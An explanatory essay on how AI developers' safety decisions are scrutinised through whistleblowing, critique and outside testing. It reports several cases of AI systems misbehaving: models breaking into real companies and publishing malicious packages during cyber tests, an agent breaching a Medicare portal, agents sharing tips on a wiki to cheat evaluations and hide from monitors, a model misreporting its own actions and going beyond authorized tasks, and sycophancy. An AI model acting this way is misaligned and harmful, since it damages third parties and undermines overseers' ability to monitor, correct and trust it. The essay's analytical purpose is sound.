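# Public criticism and whistleblowing about AI developers' safety decisions

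## What is public scrutiny of an AI developer's safety decisions?

Public scrutiny of an AI developer's safety decisions means people outside the company examining those decisions, or insiders taking a concern to someone able to act on it. A *safety decision* is a developer's choice that affects the risk from a model, such as how to test it, whether to release it, what safeguards to use and what to disclose. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make most of these decisions themselves, though California and the European Union now set some baseline rules for how they document and report them.

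Many leading developers have published a *safety framework*, which commits the company in advance by stating which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, first proposed such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the published frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and some form of internal and external oversight. According to the UK government, setting thresholds and responses in advance lets a company prepare for dangers before they arise, provided it is ready to pause when the safeguards are missing.

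### One model, from training to release

OpenAI's documents show where decisions are made as a model moves through the process. The first decision is which capabilities to look for. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion did not meet these criteria, so OpenAI handles it under other policies.

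OpenAI sets two danger levels, "High" and "Critical", for each category of risk it tracks. A model reaches "High" in biology, for example, if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. "Critical" means a kind of threat without ready precedent. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or order deeper study, which may include experts trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. The scores alone do not determine the decision, because OpenAI also considers other evidence, including how far it trusts the tests.

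A model called Astra strained this procedure in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. One way a model can reach that level is by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework's prescribed response is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying that it paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

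OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, which put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of its computing. The revision broke no promise, because OpenAI had said in the 2025 text that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical. But the company was rewriting its rule just as the rule began to constrain it. The published documents do not show whether it did so out of prudence or convenience.

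Developers also choose safeguards at every stage of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides that life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A safety review of both the model and its safeguards precedes each move to the next stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues.

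Outsiders can easily overlook the middle stage, when OpenAI's staff use a model for real work before the public gets it. The model can then reach the internet and the company's internal chat, source code and infrastructure. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI itself describes this as a large change in risk. Yet the company decides to allow this internal use before it publishes its main public account of the model.

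OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and makes a recommendation on the release. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a safety committee of the board oversees the decision. Below the board, the final decision therefore rests with executives who are also responsible for the company's products and finances. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly admits the change, and that it stays more protective than the other company.

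Last, the developer decides what to disclose. A *system card* is the document it publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its results in each tracked category and its reasons for releasing the model, but it may redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property. Any employee may propose disclosing an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if opinions differ. This group also advises on the safeguards, so it may have to decide whether to disclose their failure.

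### Who can object, and with what in hand

People dispute these decisions through three channels, which differ in what they let a critic know and say.

*Whistleblowing* occurs when a current or former insider discloses a danger or wrongdoing to someone who may be able to act on it. The insider may report within the company, through a hotline, a compliance officer or the board, or go to a regulator or the public. In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former staff of frontier companies sought more freedom to report outside the company. Insiders see more than anyone else, but not everything. OpenAI allows employees to request a summary of a model's test results and of the committee's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

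Two kinds of contract can restrict what an insider says. A *confidentiality agreement*, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids a person to disclose specified information. A *non-disparagement agreement* forbids a person to criticise the company, even using only public information. An engineer bound only by an NDA may write an article calling the tests in a published system card weak, but the same article would breach a non-disparagement agreement.

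A *published critique* is an outsider's public, reasoned objection to a safety decision or a safety claim. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, several safety experts praised the clearer risk categories and others voiced concern (Fortune, 2025). Both groups could comment without permission, but they relied on the text that OpenAI had chosen to publish. Critics who want more information often depend on insiders. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants far more public pressure on AI companies, based one of his objections to Anthropic on the leaked text of a federal bill that the company had been circulating privately.

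*Third-party assessment* is the testing or review of a model, safeguard or incident by a body outside the developer. The term covers very different arrangements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reserves "third party" for evaluators with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer, and calls a developer's contractors "second parties". Many of the best-known outside tests would not meet this stricter definition. For example, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has its assessors sign NDAs, approves their publications and offers to pay all of them, though some decline. OpenAI also decides whether a model warrants outside testing.

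| Critic | Can see | Gets paid by | May publish | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | Internal tests, documents and discussions, within the limits of the job | The developer, until departure | What contracts and the law allow | Dismissal, a lawsuit, future work in the field |
| Author of a published critique | Frameworks, system cards, the released model, leaks | An employer, funder or audience outside the developer | Nearly anything, within the law | Reputation, if the critique is wrong |
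| Assessor invited by the developer | Whatever unreleased models and records the developer shares | Often the developer | Findings that the developer has reviewed | Future access |
| Tester without an invitation | The released model | A university, a funder or nobody | Their own findings | A ban from the service, or legal action |

The last row reflects earlier research, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, which found that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research. Anyone who probes a model uninvited therefore works under an implied threat. Across the table, the people who know the most about a decision tend to be the least free to write about it, because they have signed the most agreements restricting what they can say.

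*Embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer, are meant to ease that trade-off. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these organisations may receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a published critique of the terms of this third-party assessment, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but objected that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

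### Authority and the information gap

Developers have good reasons to claim authority on safety questions. They have the model, including versions nobody else can use, along with its training data, test results and records of how it behaves in use. They also employ many of the people who know how to run the tests.

Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it to reach High capability in biology or cyberattack by attempting the retraining itself. It asked outsiders to review its methods and results because, it said, such work takes infrastructure and expertise not commonly available outside the major laboratories. The reviewers spent several weeks on the material. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions. The reviewers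 were able to improve an experiment they could not have run themselves only because OpenAI had shown them how it worked.

The same possession that supports the developer's claim to authority also creates an *information gap*, because the developer holds most of the evidence others could use to judge its decisions. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness. The average was 47% for information about risks, 31% for the measures taken against them and 15% for a model's effects once in use. Those scores predate California's transparency law and the newer frameworks, so they are a poor guide to current disclosure. Better reporting narrows the gap but doesn't remove it, because the developer still chooses which tests to run and which to report in a system card.

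A gap between what a company knows and what it tells the public can do harm even when its experts make no technical mistake. Bommasani and colleagues recount how ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with considerable accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. This is not evidence that any AI company is hiding a comparable finding, but it shows that the risk of a developer withholding what it knows is separate from the risk of it being mistaken, and that greater expertise reduces only the risk of mistakes.

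People outside the company also have relevant knowledge. Journalists, academics and ordinary users are often the first to notice harm from a technology, and thousands of outside testers will try things that a company's own staff would not think of. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of what they build. They propose a "trust but verify" approach, which recognizes developers' distinctive insight but has others check their claims.

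### How large a risk, and how much is acceptable

Suppose everyone inside and outside the company agreed that releasing a certain model carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to an accident that would kill 100 people. With the technical question settled, they could still disagree about whether to release the model, because that also depends on what the benefits are worth, who receives them, who bears the danger and whether those people had any say.

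OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document of May 2026 written to meet legal requirements, has separate sections on analysing a risk and determining whether to accept it. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI's 2025 framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The imagined accident would fall within the scope of the newer document but far below the threshold of the older one. OpenAI says the higher threshold lets it give the gravest risks attention in proportion to their size. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns priorities, and no test of a model could show whether the threshold should be 50 deaths or 5,000.

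In practice, applying a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" requires both an estimate and a value judgement, and the same committee makes both. Even the estimate involves a choice about how to treat uncertainty. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold only because it could not rule this out. How much doubt should trigger precautions depends on whether one would rather risk delaying a harmless model or releasing a dangerous one.

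A developer's expertise bears most directly on the size of a risk. The developer has a weaker claim to the final say on whether that risk is acceptable, though it can still contribute, since it knows what a safeguard would require and what a delay would forgo. By Wiblin's reading, Anthropic's draft bill would have left the power to stop a dangerous training run with one cabinet secretary and one federal court, and in practice would mostly have left the company to decide for itself. He objects that, in this most extreme case, so few people should not decide whether to risk everyone's lives, and a critic can make that objection while accepting every number the company has published.

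Even an expert developer can be wrong about a safety decision. Is that enough to show that its decisions should face public scrutiny, or does the argument also need premises about how reliable the critics are and what effects their criticism has? If so, how far are those premises true of whistleblowing, published critique and third-party assessment?

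## Have AI developers made safety decisions that were wrong?

AI developers have made wrong safety decisions, and in several cases they have said so. Identifying which decisions were wrong is harder, because a bad outcome, an apology or a public outcry can follow a decision that was defensible at the time.

### What counts as an error

A developer can be wrong about a fact, such as believing that a test machine has no internet connection when it does. It can also have the relevant facts and judge them badly, by giving too much weight to one result and too little to another. And it can break a commitment, for instance by releasing a model before completing a promised test. This is an error by the company's own standard even if the model proves harmless. A developer can also follow its safety framework fully and still make a wrong decision because of a false belief or bad judgement.

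Whether a safety decision was wrong depends on what the company knew, or could easily have found out, when it decided. Disagreement alone does not show an error, because people who agree on the size of a risk can still differ over whether to accept it. A bad outcome does not show one either. If a developer correctly puts the chance of an accident at one in a thousand and has good reasons to accept that chance, the decision was sound even if the accident happens. Likewise, a reckless release that happens to hurt nobody was still a mistake, though few people will ever look into it.

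That test is hard to apply to a case from Canada. In June 2025 OpenAI employees flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who had described gun violence to the chatbot. About a dozen staff debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it. The company banned the account but judged that the activity did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat. Months later police suspected that person of a mass shooting. OpenAI's Sam Altman apologised to the town, and the premier of British Columbia called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026).

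The shooting does not prove that the staff misjudged what they read. Determining that would require seeing the messages and knowing how many similar accounts belong to people who never hurt anyone. If the staff applied the criteria correctly, any fault lies in the criteria, which set how likely violence must be before a company reports a user to the police. Reasonable people disagree about that threshold. The apology expresses regret but does not establish whether the decision was an error.

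### A release over the testers' doubts

OpenAI has been much plainer about an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

During reinforcement learning, a mix of signals rewards the model for some responses over others. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

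Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the experts who talk to each new model before release said this one "felt" slightly off. They complained mainly about tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. The tests required for release did not measure it, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it.

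By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI wrote that the launch "was the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account it had published earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

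OpenAI had good reason to give the testers' unease more weight, even though it was vague and the numbers were good. The company had no separate test for sycophancy, and the numbers were weak evidence about it. People often like flattery, so a test that counts approval can give a model a higher score because it is sycophantic. OpenAI itself says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The case is a fairly clear example of poor judgement on evidence the company already had, so the criticism does not depend on hindsight.

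### A false belief about a test

Anthropic's best-documented error began with incorrect information in the instructions for its model, Claude. Developers use *capture-the-flag* exercises to test how well a model can attack computers. The model must break into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic ran some of these exercises with Irregular, a security firm that builds test environments. According to the instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

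Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models attacked real systems during exercises. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company over four runs, extracting credentials and getting into a database that held several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it concluded that the target was real and carried on. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model collected and used to get further into its systems. A third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into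 one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic chose to run these models without the safeguards it adds for public release, in an environment whose isolation it had not confirmed. It leaves those safeguards off to measure what the underlying model can do, and it concedes that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. It also names precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live. A developer about to set a model to attack computers could have found out fairly easily whether those computers were online, so the false belief that they were offline also reflects poor judgement about what to verify, even though relying on a specialist contractor is not reckless in itself.

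Anthropic considers the episode closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend. That distinction affects what the company should repair, but it does not make the decision to run the tests any sounder. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

Anthropic found the intrusions itself, after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It identified all three incidents on 24 July and made them public on 30 July. The earliest dated from April, so the mistake had gone uncorrected for about three months. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to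 reach had noticed anything.

Google had a similar problem with the same contractor, Irregular. In May 2026, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during one of Irregular's tests. According to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from public online repositories in the other two. Here too the simulated company shared its name with a real one, and Irregular said someone had accidentally left internet access open. Google said the model ended each intrusion once it identified the systems as real.

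These failures are not independent, because the contractor Irregular was also involved in similar incidents that OpenAI and Meta disclosed. Counting each company's incident as a separate mistake may therefore overstate the number of mistakes. The overlap is still worrying, because several developers can inherit one contractor's mistake and all of them may miss it for months.

### Telling people late

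OpenAI has admitted to making poor decisions about whom to tell, and when, after an incident in Australia. In June 2026, one of its *agents*, a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system.

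Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the breach, using emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later.

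For up to 54 days, OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect what its agent had done. OpenAI then knew for at least another 29 days and chose not to tell the agency. The Australian government was responsible for some of the later delay, because the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the decision to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he opened with an apology, called the response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learnt that it is better to inform people even when it has only partial information.

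The portal's weakness was still there when Services Australia checked in mid-September, so anyone else who found it during the weeks OpenAI waited could have used it. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, which limits the harm but doesn't make the wait a good idea. Wanting to establish the facts before sending a warning is understandable, because a vague or mistaken one wastes the recipient's time, but the company could have described the weakness first and sent the rest of its findings later.

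OpenAI has conceded less about its agents' use of DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. For roughly two months, the agents exchanged tips there for cheating on evaluations and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published their report in early September.

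OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The researchers saw the agents' activity stop abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, and inferred that staff had found out and shut the agents down. This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits the employees' account.

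OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that the company also said more transparency was needed. Within two weeks, OpenAI had published a reporting framework and six previously undisclosed examples of models misbehaving. The lack of a standard is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI broke an industry rule, but a weak defense of its silence as a wise choice, since a company can disclose an incident without being required to.

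It is unclear whether OpenAI broke a legal duty. Nolan reports that no American law required disclosure, but that developers of models classified as riskiest under the European Union's AI Act must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the gravest within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

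OpenAI's silence about early warning signs likely harmed other developers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* notes that OpenAI's teams had seen signs as early as May of agents breaking out of their test environments. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic started searching its own records within two days. An earlier warning might have prompted the same search before some of the faulty tests were run.

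Irregular told Google about the Gemini intrusions at the end of July, but Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. According to the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google maintains that the incidents did not require public disclosure. It argued that nobody had come to harm and compared the episode to a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Google spokesperson Heather Adkins said the model had "acted appropriately". Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, disagreed, saying that models are going outside their bounds and carrying out actual cyberattacks.

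The comparison with a bug bounty is poor, because a company that offers one has agreed to let people try to break in, while these three companies became targets by accident. Google's other reason is better. If the model stopped by itself and did no damage, and other developers had already described the same fault, another announcement would have taught the public less. People who think every unauthorised intrusion by an AI system should be public will still object, but their disagreement with Google is about which incidents developers should disclose. The known facts do not show that Google was mistaken about anything when it kept quiet.

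### Errors that developers catch themselves

A list of failures omits decisions that went well, such as OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was the successor to the Astra model that had strained OpenAI's safety framework that summer. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some internal tests the new model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

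The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI decided that the gain did not make up for the loss and cancelled a launch planned for the following month.

This is evidence that internal testing can work. It also suggests that OpenAI learnt from GPT-4o, because after that episode it had promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when other measurements looked good. The evidence is a little weaker because the company was under heavy public scrutiny at the time, which may also have influenced the decision. Outsiders also know how the model behaved only from OpenAI's description, so they cannot check whether the company chose the right standard.

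Developers also detected many of the incidents above themselves. Anthropic found its three intrusions, and Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it. In other cases, outsiders noticed first. DseWiki's moderators were deleting the agents' pages in June. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by then, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

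Outsiders have mattered more for making problems public than for finding them. The public learned of the wiki from independent researchers and Reuters, and of the Gemini intrusions after a newspaper asked about them. In both cases the developer already knew, or according to its employees had known for weeks, so better internal testing would not have made the problems public.

### What companies say about their own fallibility

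Developers already accept that they can be wrong in general. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that it had missed an important problem even with what it thought were all the right checks in place. Anthropic has acknowledged that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July, and it urged other developers to search their own records. In September 2026, Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined calls for slower AI development and stronger safety measures. Asking for stronger measures implies that the present ones may fall short, but not that any particular decision was wrong.

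Specific admissions are stronger evidence because they expose the company to blame. "This was the wrong call" accepts blame for a particular decision. Altman admitted much less when he said of OpenAI's late disclosures, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch and two co-authors (2026), quotes his remark and argues that a company left to police itself shares only what it wants and hides the rest. The Medicare case only partly fits this argument, because OpenAI told the agency late but before the agency had noticed anything.

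Even when a company frankly admits an error, it chooses how to describe the error. Anthropic's post ends by listing how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and nearly all the differences favor Anthropic. The list may be accurate, but readers can check it only against the transcripts Anthropic releases, and the company at first planned to release just one, to protect the victims. An admission is good evidence that an error happened but weaker evidence of how serious it was, and a lack of admissions is very weak evidence about whether a company has made errors.

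### Why nobody can state an error rate

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the closest thing to a tally, lists 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In 25 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

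METR did not draw these cases as a representative sample:

| Where METR found the incidents | Number | How they entered the list |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' abilities | 18 | METR picked the most interesting after a quick, ad hoc review. It had found more than 100 solutions that cheated |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents, and METR kept the incidents with enough detail |
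| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | The same search |
| Companies in the pilot study | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

Nearly half the catalogue comes from Anthropic's system cards, most likely because Anthropic published more detail. A developer that published nothing would have added nothing to the public part of the list, so using the numbers to rank companies would penalise those that disclosed more.

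The catalogue also includes only incidents that somebody caught. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its records, and it concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. This is mildly reassuring, but an agent that did erase its records would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue, and METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

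Even a complete count of agent incidents would not measure how many wrong decisions developers made. If a developer tests a model, sees it cheat and holds it back, the developer has decided well, but the cheating still counts as an incident. OpenAI's 29 days of silence towards Services Australia would not be counted, because no agent made that choice.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to break-ins. All six stemmed from the same unchecked belief about the test environments, so a tiny rate of harmful runs could result from a decision that was plainly wrong.

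Calculating how often AI developers make wrong safety decisions would require counting the sound ones too. Ten confirmed errors would be half of 20 decisions but only 0.5% of 2,000, and nobody outside the companies has a full list of their decisions about tests, safeguards, releases and disclosures. The known cases are also a skewed sample. Dramatic failures attract reporters, which makes developers look worse than they are. Undetected failures and risky decisions that happened to turn out well go unnoticed, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

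METR has asked companies to log agent incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and in the autumn of 2026 it was spending over $500,000 a day to search its records for more. Such work will make the list of failures more complete. The cases known so far show that developers do make wrong safety decisions and that outsiders have sometimes been the first to notice the results, but they don't show how often developers' decisions are wrong.

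## Does the fact that an authority can be wrong justify scrutinising it?

The fact that an authority can be wrong does not by itself justify scrutinising it, because everyone can be wrong, including the people who do the scrutinising. The usual argument for public scrutiny of AI developers is very short:

1. An AI developer, however expert, can be wrong about a safety decision.
2. Therefore the public should scrutinise developers' safety decisions.

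The *fallibility premise*, that an authority can be wrong, is not enough to justify scrutinising it. Critics, journalists and regulators can be wrong too, so if the premise were enough, somebody should also scrutinise them, and somebody else should scrutinise those people, without end. The premise is equally true of a company's choice of office furniture, where mistakes are probably common and outsiders have no reason to care. The argument needs further premises to explain why safety decisions are different from choices of furniture, and why outside scrutiny adds more than another fallible opinion.

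### The missing premises

A fuller version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers sometimes make wrong safety decisions.
2. Some of those errors do serious harm, including to people outside the company.
3. The developer's own checks leave some of the harmful errors uncorrected.
4. Outsiders can detect some of the errors that remain, early enough for somebody to correct them.
5. Scrutiny costs less than the errors it prevents.
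6. Therefore outsiders should scrutinise developers' safety decisions.

The conclusion also relies on a modest moral assumption, that a practice is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes.

The record of admitted errors supports the first three premises. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o went into a product with hundreds of millions of users, and Anthropic's false belief that its test machines were offline led to break-ins at real companies before anyone corrected it. Internal checks sometimes work, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but the third premise requires only that they sometimes fail.

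The fourth premise requires outsiders to find errors that insiders miss, and somebody to act on what they say. If a company makes ten harmful errors in a year, its staff might correct six. If outsiders then learn enough to object to two of the other four, and the company acts on one objection, scrutiny has corrected one error out of ten. It would have corrected none if the outsiders had noticed only the six that the staff were already fixing. Outsiders can find errors that the company misses even if they know much less than it does overall.

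The argument for scrutiny doesn't require critics to be more reliable than the people they criticise, which answers the objection that critics are as fallible as developers, or more so. A proofreader may write much worse than a novelist and still find misprints in the novel, and the novelist can ignore any mistaken correction. Most critics of AI companies can likewise object to a release but can't stop it. The objection is stronger against critics who can halt a release, such as regulators, because their mistakes could keep a useful model from the public. Even when critics lack that power, the company has to spend time on bad objections as well as good ones. Whether scrutiny is worthwhile despite these drawbacks depends on how accurate the critics are, which can't be inferred from the premise that developers can be wrong.

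### Silencing critics and ignoring them

The best-known argument that human error justifies open criticism is in the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that people who suppress an opinion because they are sure it is false may be mistaken, and then everyone else loses the chance to exchange an error for the truth. "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility," he writes, because the censors decide the question for people who never get to hear the other side. He thinks suppression does harm even when the opinion is false, since people understand a true belief better after seeing it challenged by an error.

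Mill raises a good objection on his opponents' behalf. Governments levy taxes and go to war on judgements that may be mistaken, and nobody concludes that they should never do either. People who refused to act on fallible beliefs would never act at all. His opponents can therefore ask why a government may not ban an opinion it believes is dangerous, even though that belief may be wrong.

Mill replies that acting on a belief is different from protecting it against refutation. People may presume that an opinion is true when others have had every opportunity to contest it and have failed. Forbidding them to contest it removes the reason for presuming it true. He thinks people can rely on human judgement only because they can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, so the means of correction must stay available. He notes that even the Catholic Church listens to a "devil's advocate"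 before it declares someone a saint.

By this standard, an AI developer that considers the objections to a release and then goes ahead has done nothing wrong. A developer that makes departing staff sign a non-disparagement agreement comes closer to what Mill condemns. He was writing mainly about governments and public opinion, and a contract signed in return for money is not a law. But the agreement similarly gives the public less reason for confidence in the company, because former employees may be silent only because they aren't allowed to criticise it.

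Mill also anticipates people who would suppress an opinion because they think it harmful, whether or not it is true. He replies that the harm is also a matter of opinion, so the censor still has to be right about the harm, which nobody is allowed to dispute. An AI company might argue that public criticism of its tests would help a less careful rival. The company could be right, but other people would have to hear both the criticism and the company's answer to judge.

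Mill's argument for the freedom to criticise does not by itself establish a right to a company's confidential information. It supports a researcher's freedom to call a safety test weak, but does not entitle the researcher to see the full results. The company may have good reasons to withhold them, for instance if they would show an attacker where a safeguard fails. But Mill's argument does affect how far outsiders should trust a safety claim when they cannot see the evidence for it. On his account, people can be confident in a claim because it has survived attempts to refute it, and hardly anyone can attempt to refute a safety claim without the data. A developer that withholds the data, even for a good reason, therefore cannot cite the lack of a refutation as evidence that it is right.

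The lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen answered Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), in a chapter on the liberty of thought and discussion. He denied that suppressing an opinion requires a claim to infallibility. His example was a law forbidding people to deny that London Bridge exists. The law would be pointless, but lawmakers would have every reason to be sure the bridge exists, without having to think themselves infallible.

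Stephen is right that a person can be justifiably certain of one thing while admitting mistakes about others, so Mill's slogan overstates his case. But Mill's point about what justifies confidence still holds. Anyone who doubts that London Bridge exists can go and look at it, but few outsiders can inspect an unreleased model.

Stephen also doubted that free discussion leads people towards the truth, according to Stuart Warner's foreword to the 1993 Liberty Fund edition of the book. Stephen valued liberty as a means to society's well-being. He rejected any simple principle about when to protect it and wanted to compare the advantages and disadvantages of liberty and compulsion in particular cases. Warner admires the book but concedes that Stephen sometimes misreads Mill.

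Stephen's approach sets a harder test for public scrutiny than Mill's. Defenders of such scrutiny would have to show that criticism of AI companies corrects more errors than it spreads. This is hard to show for published critiques, because a misleading article about a model can reach more people than the company's careful reply. It is easier to show when a few informed people examine the evidence privately, as when an employee goes to a regulator or an outside body tests a model.

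### The case for deference

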